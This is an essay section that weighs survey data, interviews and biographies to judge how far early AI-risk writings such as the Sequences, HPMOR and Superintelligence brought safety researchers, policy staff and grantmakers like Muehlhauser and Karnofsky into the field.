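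LessWrong and HPMOR had introduced a somewhat larger share of Rose's respondents than of respondents to the EA Survey in the same year. Wait But Why had introduced a surprising number, half as many as Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Some of these readers had come through Urban's posts on AI, and others through his post about careers, which links to 80,000 Hours. The blog was not on the list of 34, and only a few respondents called it important in open-ended answers.

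The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, at age 20. About half therefore found them while the early writings were still most of what a general reader could find on AI risk. But the ideas included giving to effective charities, so that half would also include someone who discovered GiveWell in 2013 and did not think about AI until 2018. Thirteen respondents said they found two of these sets of ideas separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected.

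### The 2023 repeat

Coefficient Giving has published more precise figures for 2023 in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya Bergal, who makes grants to organisations that bring people into the field. The 329 respondents included employees of AI laboratories, staff of important technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. As in 2020, they listed their four most important influences before seeing any suggestions. The table gives the most relevant answers.

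| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
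| FHI | 9 | 3% |

More than twice as many people named Yudkowsky as named any other author, including MacAskill and Ord, two of the philosophers who founded effective altruism. Between 37 and 61 people, or 11 to 19 per cent, named at least one of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong. The number is 37 if everyone who named Bostrom or LessWrong also named Yudkowsky, and 61 if nobody named more than one of the three. This range covers everything the two authors and the forum had published by 2023, including essays Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. The share for texts from before 2016 must be lower, but the figures don't show by how much.

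Yudkowsky's influence doesn't seem to have fallen between the two surveys. In 2020, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named the Centre for Effective Altruism in their free answers, yet only two of the listed influences were chosen more often. Those two were very probably 80,000 Hours and the local groups, which ranked highest after Rose applied the weights. If so, fewer than 8 per cent named Yudkowsky's works in 2020, compared with 11 per cent in 2023. This makes a collapse in his influence unlikely, but a gap of a few points between two selected groups is too small to prove that it grew, especially since staff had to use their judgement to sort the free answers.

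Bergal published the figures to argue that programmes for bringing people into the field are effective. Her strongest evidence is that 60 per cent of respondents named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. But her team also chose the respondents, and it was likely to know many people from the programmes it funded. The share for university groups and conferences may therefore be too high for the field as a whole, and the share for people who read something and applied for a job too low.

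She also asked eight people who she thought were doing valuable work how they got into it. Two of them mentioned early writings. One received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. The other read HPMOR and LessWrong at school, but didn't expect human-level AI soon until he came back to the idea through effective altruism in about 2020. The eight accounts are mostly about friends, student groups, workshops and short technical courses. Two people mentioned *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, which seems to have drawn in some later students as *Superintelligence* did earlier ones.

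### Smaller and less direct samples

Interviews suggest a larger role for the early writings. In the early 2020s, an interviewer who wanted to help newcomers asked eleven safety researchers from various organisations about their careers. Three said *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' articles. At least six of the eleven mentioned some early text or forum, including one who had read the SL4 mailing list in about 2003 and another who had read Urban's posts. The sample is small, so each person counts for about nine percentage points. All eleven were familiar with effective altruism or the rationality community, and most were active in one or both, so they were not a random sample.

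Apart, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, surveyed 70 people about the arguments for AI risk. One of its staff summed up the subject as "what converted you", which is almost exactly the right question for this section, in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which compares several questionnaires from 2021 and 2022. He offered to share the anonymous results privately, which doesn't help readers compare them with the published surveys.

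The article also covers a survey from early 2021 by AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. An organiser later estimated, based on when the answers arrived, that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles had told his viewers about the survey, so their share of the responses does not show that he recruited half the field. The same problem affects any survey that spreads mainly through LessWrong.

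Many researchers outside the safety community had not heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers and found that only 39 per cent had heard of it. The early writings had either not reached most of the people best qualified to work on the problem or not impressed them enough for them to remember the term.

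About 125 alignment researchers answered a longer online questionnaire in 2024, in return for a $40 donation each. It covered their background, personality, moral values and opinions about research, but not how they had entered the field. Most were under 30, so they were 21 or younger at the end of 2015, and many were at school when *Superintelligence* came out. They could have read the early writings as teenagers or later, but few can have begun their careers before newer texts were available. One reader suspected that the respondents were more junior and less involved than "alignment researcher" suggests. The organisers replied that about 80 per cent had funding for their work and that some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

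### Has the share fallen?

Among effective altruists, LessWrong's share of newcomers has clearly fallen. In a 2014 survey of 813 members of the movement, the three most common ways of first hearing about it were LessWrong, friends and Giving What We Can. LessWrong's lead may have been partly due to the organisers advertising the survey there. One effective altruist guessed that an early round of the survey had reached between a quarter and a half of the movement, but a much larger share of its LessWrong users.

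By 2019 personal contact was the most common source, named by 14 per cent of the 2,137 people who answered the question, whenever they had joined. LessWrong and 80,000 Hours had 9.6 per cent each. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 80,000 Hours had brought in a larger share of newcomers, 17 per cent in both 2018 and 2019, while LessWrong "has clearly declined in influence". Podcasts then grew quickly as a source. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 15.2 per cent of the people who joined that year had first heard of the movement on a podcast, and more than half of those who gave details named the writer Sam Harris's podcast. The *EA Survey 2022* still listed LessWrong and Alexander's blogs among the sources that had become less common.

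The survey is good evidence about effective altruism but only indirect evidence about AI safety, because someone who goes straight from LessWrong to an AI safety job may never think of themselves as an effective altruist or fill it in. Its question was also about where people first heard of the movement, which is the weakest kind of influence someone can report when describing how they joined.

The growth of the field is a better reason to expect a lower share. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Even if the early writings had brought in all of the few dozen, those people would now be only a few per cent of the field. The writings can account for a large share today only if they also brought in many of the people who joined later.

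Those later arrivals could enter the field in many more ways. BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of just over a thousand people in the field, since almost all of them would have had to take a BlueDot course. The field may have grown a good deal since that estimate, or BlueDot may count jobs more generously. Some of the students may also have had such jobs already. 80,000 Hours itself supposes only that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 about 10 per cent more likely to join, which would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers.

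Fellowships have grown even faster. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, began as a part-time project by students at Stanford. By 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, expected AI safety fellowships to train a total of about 2,000 research fellows that year, along with about 300 people for other work. Many of the fellows will not stay, but if even one in ten did, they would outnumber the whole field in 2017. This growth is well funded. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* puts the spending of Coefficient Giving's team at over $150 million in 2025.

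Only six of the 329 respondents to the 2023 survey named MATS, a training programme, and five named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Both would probably rank much higher in a survey of people who joined the field in 2025 or 2026. That survey would also need a question about what the courses assigned, because a student who reads a chapter of *Superintelligence* for a class might credit the class rather than the book.

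Newcomers also had newer things to read. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late 2024 fundraising post by the organisation that runs LessWrong, claims that learning enough from public texts to contribute to alignment research took over 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, but that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours with the best material on LessWrong could be enough. A decrease is plausible, although the organisation was describing its own achievement. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published clear introductions to several major research programmes, so beginners no longer had to work through the Sequences and MIRI's papers to find out what people were working on.

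In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", an essay in which he wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. The fundraising post quotes John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, as saying he would not be surprised if most of the people who got into alignment in the following year did so mainly because of that essay. Many newcomers had told him that they hadn't realised how bad things looked, or had assumed that MIRI had the problem under control.

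The group Wentworth was talking about is large. About 75 per cent of the alignment researchers who answered the 2024 questionnaire had been doing the work for over a year, but only about 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more, so roughly a third had started at about the time he describes. His explanation is much less certain. He based it on occasional conversations, and the newcomers who talk to a researcher known for his LessWrong posts are likely to be LessWrong readers. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, midway through that period, and many people who had never heard of Yudkowsky began to worry about AI because of it.

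Even if Wentworth is right, the essay came out more than six years too late to count as an early writing. It does show that the author and the forum could still recruit people. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that activity on LessWrong had grown to about twice its old peak, with many measures at their highest in 2023. People were arriving at a site that had formed around the Sequences, but they mostly read new writing there.

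The number of people who came through the early writings may well have risen while their share fell. If 11 per cent, as in the 2023 survey, of a thousand people named Yudkowsky's writing, that would be 110 people, more than worked in the entire field in 2017. The calculation is rough because the survey included people outside AI safety and did not separate his old essays from his new ones.

### The readers whom no survey reached

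All these figures come from people who joined and stayed. Rose described the 2020 survey as mainly a collection of success stories, with very little about people who had started towards this kind of work and then turned away, or who might have started under different conditions. Open Philanthropy also tended to leave out people who were around early but had done nothing impressive since, so someone the Sequences persuaded in 2010 to spend three unproductive years on AI safety had almost no chance of appearing.

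The surveys can therefore be used to estimate what share of safety staff credit the early writings, but not what share of readers became safety staff. The two shares can be very different. *Superintelligence* has sold over 250,000 copies, so even if all of the thousand or so people who worked in the field in 2025 had joined because they bought it, that would be only about one recruit for every 250 copies.

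Leaving these readers out can also make two routes look equally good when they are not. Suppose a forum and a university course each bring 50 people into the field, but the forum puts off 500 capable people and the course puts off 10. In a survey of staff, the two would get the same score. 80,000 Hours thinks it is rare for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that people who never got involved are hard to survey.

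Researchers could instead start with the readers. They could take a list of the participants in the Singularity Institute's 2011 courses, or of the olympiad contestants who were to receive HPMOR as a prize, and find out what each person was doing ten years later. This would also cover readers who went into other fields.

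## Which safety researchers name the early writings as their way in?

Surveys combine anonymous answers, while interviews and biographies can show how particular people entered the field. But prominent researchers have often talked about their work without explaining what first interested them in it. None of the five researchers discussed here names an early text as his way in. Only Jan Leike gives a written explanation, and he credits things he read online without saying what they were.

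The other four are Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah. All five have worked on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and most have led a team there. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research and has tested models for dangerous capabilities.

This is a small convenience sample. A fuller one would include Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Chris Olah of Anthropic, and the heads of three independent groups: Beth Barnes of METR, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. It would also include Geoffrey Irving, Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks, to test whether academic machine learning was a separate route into the field. These eight may well have published accounts of how they entered the field, but the count below does not include them.

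| Person | Safety role | When he entered | What he credits | Text named | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Led alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI | About 2012 | Reading online, then a mathematical model of AGI | None | Absent, on a strict reading |
| Paul Christiano | Ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, founded ARC | Well before 2017 | Not stated | None | No grade |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic | Not stated | A text that drew him to one research agenda | An FAQ from 2018 | No grade |
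| Neel Nanda | Leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind | After graduating in 2020 | A year spent exploring the field | None | No grade |
| Rohin Shah | Researcher on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | During his doctorate | Not stated | None | No grade |

"No grade" means the person didn't say in his statement how he came to care about AI safety, so it can't be used to tell whether the early writings influenced him. Any of the five may have named a text in another interview.

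On a strict reading, none of the five credits the early writings. The count rises to one if Leike's online reading included them, and to five if the other four also read them, so the evidence is compatible with almost any answer.

Five people would be too few to draw a conclusion from, even if all of them had answered the question. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, between 11 and 19 per cent of respondents named Yudkowsky, Bostrom or LessWrong among their strongest influences. If 15 per cent of all safety researchers would do so, the chance that none of five picked at random would is 0.85^5, or about 44 per cent.

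By contrast, at least six of the eleven researchers interviewed about their careers in the early 2020s mentioned an early text or forum. If the same share of all researchers would mention one when asked, the chance that none of five would do so is only about 2 per cent. The two groups may really differ, but a simpler explanation is that the eleven were talking to someone who wanted to know how people enter the field.

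Nate Soares, who led MIRI, names the Sequences as his way into the field and would fit in a broader sample of safety leaders. But adding him now would bias the count, because his clear account of their influence made him a well-known example.

### Jan Leike: online reading and a theory of AGI

In *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Leike said he got into AGI and AGI safety by "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". This was around 2012, when he was taking a master's degree and wondering what to do with his career. He had a background in mathematics and computer science and was working on software verification, which means proving that a program does what it should.

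Little about AGI safety was online in 2012 apart from the early writings, so Leike probably read some of them. But he may also have read a good deal about how to build AGI, and he didn't say which part of his reading convinced him that safety mattered. The early writings could have been his main reason, one of several, or just his first contact with the subject.

Then he came across AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal AGI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The agent receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be producing its observations, then searches every possible sequence of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build such an agent, because it would have to run infinitely many programs at once, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

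This excited Leike. Deep learning had not yet taken over AI research, so he could not tell what a real AGI would look like, and AIXI let him study the question in general terms. He went to the Australian National University to do a doctorate under Hutter. AIXI is a theory of intelligence, not a text about risk, so it isn't one of the early writings. Leike therefore came to AI safety partly through academic computer science.

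He also worked with MIRI and FHI, the two main institutions behind the early writings. His doctoral research led to a joint paper with MIRI on how AIXI-like agents could learn to predict one another. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that after his doctorate he spent about six months at FHI, because he still wanted to do theoretical research, and then joined DeepMind. The safety team there was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him. MIRI and FHI gave him collaborators and a job, but he was already interested in AGI safety by then.

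In the same interview, Leike advised anyone who wanted to follow him to take the conventional scientific route of earning a doctorate in machine learning, publishing papers and meeting researchers at the big conferences. He thought people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to be very successful, and that many hurried into safety before they had learned to do research. MIRI's mathematical programme was an alternative, but he suggested it probably required a doctorate in something like logic. He expected most safety researchers to come from machine learning within a few years.

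He also said that DeepMind could not find enough people who had the training and were excited about safety. A machine-learning doctorate provides only the training. The excitement could have come from the early writings, even for people who learned all their technical skills at a university. Their short biographies might list a degree, a supervisor and a laboratory but leave out the essay that made them choose the subject.

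Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and became its head of alignment. He returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in that role to discuss a new project on aligning superintelligence. He later joined Anthropic, which makes him one of the few people to have led safety work at all three laboratories.

### Paul Christiano: a long interest with no stated beginning

Christiano told TIME that he had been thinking about alignment "for a pretty long time" before he joined OpenAI in 2017. He said it made sense that, in 2012, only people who were really obsessed with humanity's long-term future or unusually excited about AI would think about the problem. He didn't say which of these applied to him or what had first interested him.

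The dates make it plausible that the early writings influenced Christiano. But he was also a theoretical computer scientist. Filan (2021), introducing him on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, said Christiano had finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines can learn from data. Someone with that training could have come to AI risk through technical work.

Interviewers have usually asked Paul Christiano about more urgent subjects than how he entered the field. TIME asked mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method he helped invent in which people rank an AI system's answers, and about why he left OpenAI in 2021 to found ARC. Patel interviewed him for just over three hours in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. The recording's eleven chapters cover subjects such as forecasts, military coups by AI and semiconductor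 shares, and none is about his start in the field.

### Evan Hubinger: a text from 2018

Hubinger has credited a 2018 text with influencing his career, but it came out too late to count as one of the early writings. It was a set of questions and answers by Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, about Christiano's research agenda, a plan for training AI systems that are too capable for people to supervise unaided. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes Hubinger as saying that he first felt he understood the whole agenda when he read Zhu's text, and that the text was probably a major reason he eventually worked on the agenda.

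Hubinger's account also doesn't explain how he entered the field. He says he was struggling with bits and pieces of Christiano's agenda, so he must already have been interested in alignment when the FAQ helped him choose a problem within it.

His early career doesn't show how he got that far. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him in another episode of AXRP, he worked as a software engineer at Google, Yelp and Ripple and designed a programming language called Coconut. He then worked on safety theory with Christiano as an intern at OpenAI and became a research fellow at MIRI. The Big Technology Podcast's *How An AI Model Learned To Be Bad* introduces him as working at Anthropic, his later employer. A programmer who ends up at MIRI has probably read some Yudkowsky, but he could have done so after becoming interested in safety for some other reason.

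The Lightcone fundraising post quotes similar praise from other researchers for newer texts. John Wentworth wrote that *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series of illustrated posts by two MIRI researchers, was the first thing he had read about alignment that seemed to address the right questions. Shah wrote that the series finally gave him some understanding of MIRI's foundational research, which suggests that MIRI's earlier technical papers did not draw him in. Oliver Habryka chose these examples to show what LessWrong had achieved since his team took it over, so he had no reason to include praise for older texts.

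### Neel Nanda: a year of exploring

Nanda writes on his website that he considers himself part of the effective altruism and rationality communities. He studied pure mathematics at Cambridge and interned at two trading firms, Jane Street and Jump Trading. He decided finance wasn't for him, and after graduating in 2020 he took a year to explore AI safety, including an internship at FHI. He later worked under Olah at Anthropic on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network.

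As a member of the rationality community, Nanda has almost certainly come across the early writings, but that doesn't show whether he found them before he became interested in AI safety. He could have found LessWrong at school and waited years for a chance to work on AI, or met its members through effective altruism when he was already looking for a job in safety.

In the Future of Life Institute's episode *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023), Nanda spends about eight minutes discussing how he chose to work on AI safety. The institute released the episode without a transcript, and the table includes no grade for it.

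He has also told 80,000 Hours how he came to lead a team at Google DeepMind. He joined expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's leader stepped down a few months later and he took over more or less "by accident". He attributes most of his success to luck and good timing, because interpretability was a tiny field when he joined and then grew quickly. This account explains his rise within AI safety but not why he entered the field.

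In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah says the adults in his life were unsupportive until he won the Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects. The money and outside approval made an unusual career possible for him, but they don't explain what drew him to AI safety.

### Rohin Shah: a change of subject during a doctorate

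Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs from a description of what they should do. According to the Machine Ethics podcast, which interviewed him, he "was convinced" that building safe, aligned AI was very important. At the start of his fourth year he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

The podcast's summary leaves out who or what convinced him. It may have been effective altruism. Shah mentions in his EA Forum profile that he used to run effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington. Such groups ranked high in both of Open Philanthropy's surveys. Organisers typically hear a lot about AI risk from other members, so he could have taken the argument seriously without reading much Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But members may also have introduced him to the early writings, and only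 Shah could say whether they did.

### Alex Turner and HPMOR

The clearest praise for an early text comes from Alex Turner, a researcher outside the sample. The Long-Term Future Fund supported his work in 2019, and he later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He graduated in 2016 from Grinnell, an American liberal arts college, and returned to give a talk about what he wished he had known as a student. He told the audience to read HPMOR, though he said this advice would sound silly. He admitted there were other ways to get the same benefits, but he knew of none better.

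In a LessWrong comment, Turner described how the novel can lead readers to the Sequences, which seem hard to understand at first. Readers see how clearly Harry thinks and wonder what it would be like to think that way. The hard part is persuading people that the novel is more than entertainment. Turner wasn't a regular reader when he found it, but he got "sucked in", which he credited to his slightly addictive personality. When his younger brother was about to start college, Turner gave him a specially printed set.

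This fits the route from HPMOR to the Sequences and then to research. But he recommends the novel for its effect on how people think, not for leading him to work on AI safety, so his praise gets no grade.

In *EA origin story round up*, a collection of effective altruists' accounts on the EA Forum, one commenter was delighted that so many of the stories began with the novel HPMOR. But these stories are about joining effective altruism, and most members of that movement do not work on AI. The routes can also be mixed. One member founded an effective altruism club at school while still knowing little about the movement, learned more from the 80,000 Hours podcast on a friend's recommendation, read a book by Derek Parfit, and met the rationalists' ideas through another friend.

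### Links to MIRI and FHI

Employment records offer some indirect evidence about the people for whom the table has no account of how they entered the field. Issa Rice's AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, links nine of the thirteen researchers named at the start of this section to two or more organisations. Five of the nine have a link with MIRI: Christiano, Leike, Krakovna, Shlegeris and Russell. Outside those five, Hubinger was a fellow at MIRI and Nanda was an intern at FHI. At least seven of the thirteen have therefore had some formal connection with MIRI or FHI, the two institutions most closely tied to the early writings.

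The true number may be higher because the database is incomplete. Rice last updated it in June 2024, and it omits Leike's affiliation with OpenAI, Olah's with Anthropic, and Nanda's with both FHI and Google DeepMind.

Such links make it likely that someone knew the early writings, but they are poor evidence of how that person entered the field. Russell was already a leading professor of AI when he spoke at FHI's conference in 2013. Leike wrote his paper with MIRI during a doctorate he had begun because he was already interested in AGI. Both men's connections could have resulted from their interest in safety rather than caused it.

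## How far did the writings reach policy staff and grantmakers?

The early writings influenced grantmakers more clearly than they influenced policy researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, took up the subject because of what he read on LessWrong. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the same organisation when it was called Open Philanthropy, read most of the Sequences and still advised donors against supporting the Singularity Institute. He changed his mind about AI risk after *Superintelligence* came out. Allan Dafoe and Miles Brundage, who both worked on AI policy at FHI, give other reasons for entering the field.

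### FHI's governance researchers

Dafoe, a political scientist, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a group within FHI. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he traced his interest in AI to reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as an undergraduate. A chart in the book projects computing power far into the future and compares it with the brains of animals, one person and all humanity. Dafoe thought the comparison crude, but it convinced him that very powerful computers would probably exist within a hundred years. Kurzweil was optimistic about what would follow, so his book is not one of the early writings on risk.

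Dafoe could not find a suitable way to study AI as a graduate student, so he studied war and peace between great powers and planned to return to AI once he had tenure. He reassured friends that there was still time, because computers could not beat people at the board game Go. When DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016, Dafoe decided he couldn't wait, contacted Bostrom and began working with FHI.

Read strictly, Dafoe's account gives the early writings no role, since a computer program prompted his change of career. They may still have affected where he went, because he turned to Bostrom. Dafoe also said that existential risk had been part of what drew him to great-power politics, though he "didn't have the word for it" at the time and only later got it from the literature.

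Brundage came from energy policy. According to his website, he took a degree in political science and spent two years at ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds energy research, before graduate school. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he had gradually moved into AI policy over the past few years because it was more neglected and could have a very large impact. He named no text as his reason, so this account also gets the grade "absent". *Superintelligence* could still have had some influence, since it came out during or shortly before the move and he admired it.

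Brundage did credit *Superintelligence* and other publications with setting out the AI safety problem and giving people a vocabulary for possible solutions, with terms such as "value alignment". The book was also a single work that people could hand to a newcomer. He didn't think AI policy had an equivalent in 2017.

Others came mainly through effective altruism. Ben Garfinkel, who later became GovAI's executive director, was considering a career in the philosophy of physics when he began to doubt that it was the most useful choice or the one with the best job prospects. At about the same time, he became interested in effective altruism and Dafoe was moving to work on the new centre.

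GovAI became a route into more powerful institutions. Dafoe had been informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and joined the company in 2021 because he thought he could advise them better from inside. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that Jade Leung, who had worked closely with him at GovAI, went on to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute. These moves show how far FHI's staff spread, but not what first interested them in AI. A fuller sample would include Jason Matheny and Helen Toner, two prominent figures in American AI policy, and could be used to check how many people entered the field through security studies.

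### Luke Muehlhauser: from LessWrong to grantmaking

Muehlhauser grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started a popular blog, Common Sense Atheism. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he writes that his interest in how people deceive themselves led him to LessWrong in about the middle of 2010. There he came across a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good that predicted an intelligence explosion.

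Muehlhauser writes that the paragraph "ran me over like a train", because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely if science kept advancing. Reading the philosophers David Hume and Joshua Greene had already led him to think that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values.

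He put his other projects aside and spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written, along with articles by Bostrom and by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He began writing for LessWrong, won a place on the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows programme, left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. The institute hired him and soon made him its executive director. Some readers of his atheism blog had thought the subject kooky, but followed him to LessWrong because he took it seriously.

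Muehlhauser entered the field mainly because of the early writings, so his account gets the top grade, as does that of Nate Soares, his successor at MIRI. Muehlhauser told the story at the start of a book meant to persuade people, so he had a motive to present his conversion as the result of an argument. But he also raised the suspicion that he had replaced one epic mission with another, and admitted there was some truth in it.

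In 2015 Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI for GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy was then taking shape. According to his Coefficient Giving staff biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, he began as a research analyst and worked on subjects including forecasting and animal consciousness before he took charge of grants for AI governance and international policy.

### What Karnofsky objected to in 2012

Karnofsky knew the argument for years before he acted on it. He co-founded GiveWell in 2007, and that year he met people who told him about Yudkowsky's views. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think donating to the Singularity Institute was a good use of money.

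Donors kept asking about the institute anyway. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's staff talked several times with the institute and its supporters, partly because GiveWell's audience was so interested in it. Many of those interested must have been LessWrong readers, since Karnofsky posted his eventual answer only there, believing that everyone who wanted to see it would. The early writings therefore affected what he worked on before they changed his opinion, because their readers wanted advice on where to give.

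In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky made three objections to the institute's case. One was that even an AI designed to be "Friendly" to humanity would be extremely dangerous. He thought that switching on such an AI would carry a more than 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the institute's argument for its safety. Nobody would have tested the theory by experiment, he argued, and one small error could be fatal.

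Karnofsky next distinguished between tools and agents. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He argued that very advanced AI could work as a tool, which would be much safer and might even help researchers solve the safety problem. He complained that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

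Finally, he objected that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Preparing a theory of Friendly goals so early seemed to him a bit like designing Facebook before the internet existed.

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive achievements or endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. He objected to its recruitment strategy too. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and similar work, which he did not think would engage the people most likely to be crucial for building AGI.

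He had read the vast majority of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he compared them to enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player, which would not prove that their author could play. The Sequences did not persuade him to support the institute, which shows that reading them was not always enough to win over even a sympathetic, well-informed reader.

Muehlhauser, then its director, read a draft and accepted much of the criticism, especially about the institute's past competence. He thought some other complaints were mistaken but agreed that the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. Yudkowsky, who wrote a separate reply about tools and agents, thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed critique.

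### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky announced his reversal on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and gave the full history in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The most important change was in how he explained experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that such an important subject must have qualified experts, and that they ignored the institute because they knew of strong objections they had not bothered to write down.

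Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have definite reasons for dismissing the risks. Open Philanthropy started a short investigation in January 2014. By June, his best guess was that people were neglecting work that might well be useful.

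*Superintelligence* then gave Karnofsky what he called his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The Puerto Rico conference in early 2015 finally convinced him that the experts had no strong objections they had not yet raised.

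He had other reasons. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and both methods seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reached its decisions. His opinion of effective altruists and of MIRI's management had also improved.

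In Karnofsky's case, the early writings were therefore one of several reasons, and their influence was unusually indirect. He had known the argument for about seven years when Bostrom's book came out. The book mattered to him mainly because its reception showed him how experts responded to a clear statement of the argument. If a leading AI researcher had written a devastating review, the same book might have confirmed his doubts. His case is also better documented than most accounts of how people entered the field, because his posts from 2010 and 2012 and his remarks from June 2014 record what he thought before he knew the outcome.

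In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's round of AI safety grants, and by 2016 Karnofsky was calling the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. His biography at the Carnegie Endowment describes Open Philanthropy as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. He would count as one person in a survey of influences, although his decisions helped pay for many other people's careers.

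He also became willing to fund the growth of the effective altruism community, and put his housemate Nick Beckstead in charge of that work. Beckstead had joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 after a research fellowship at FHI. According to his *About Me*, he later worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety and then founded the Secure AI Project. The biography leaves out how he became interested in AI.

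### Government institutes and quiet policy work

Britain and the United States both announced government AI safety institutes in late 2023. The early writings can be linked to some of their staff, though mostly indirectly. Leung came to the British institute through GovAI and OpenAI. Some alumni of the Icecone fellowship also went to work there. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, but it is unclear how he entered the field.

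Muehlhauser argued more broadly, in an online comment written while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, largely out of sight. His examples included the network of government institutes, the draft code, AI companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. He added in brackets that many of the people involved "were influenced by AI risk writings years before".

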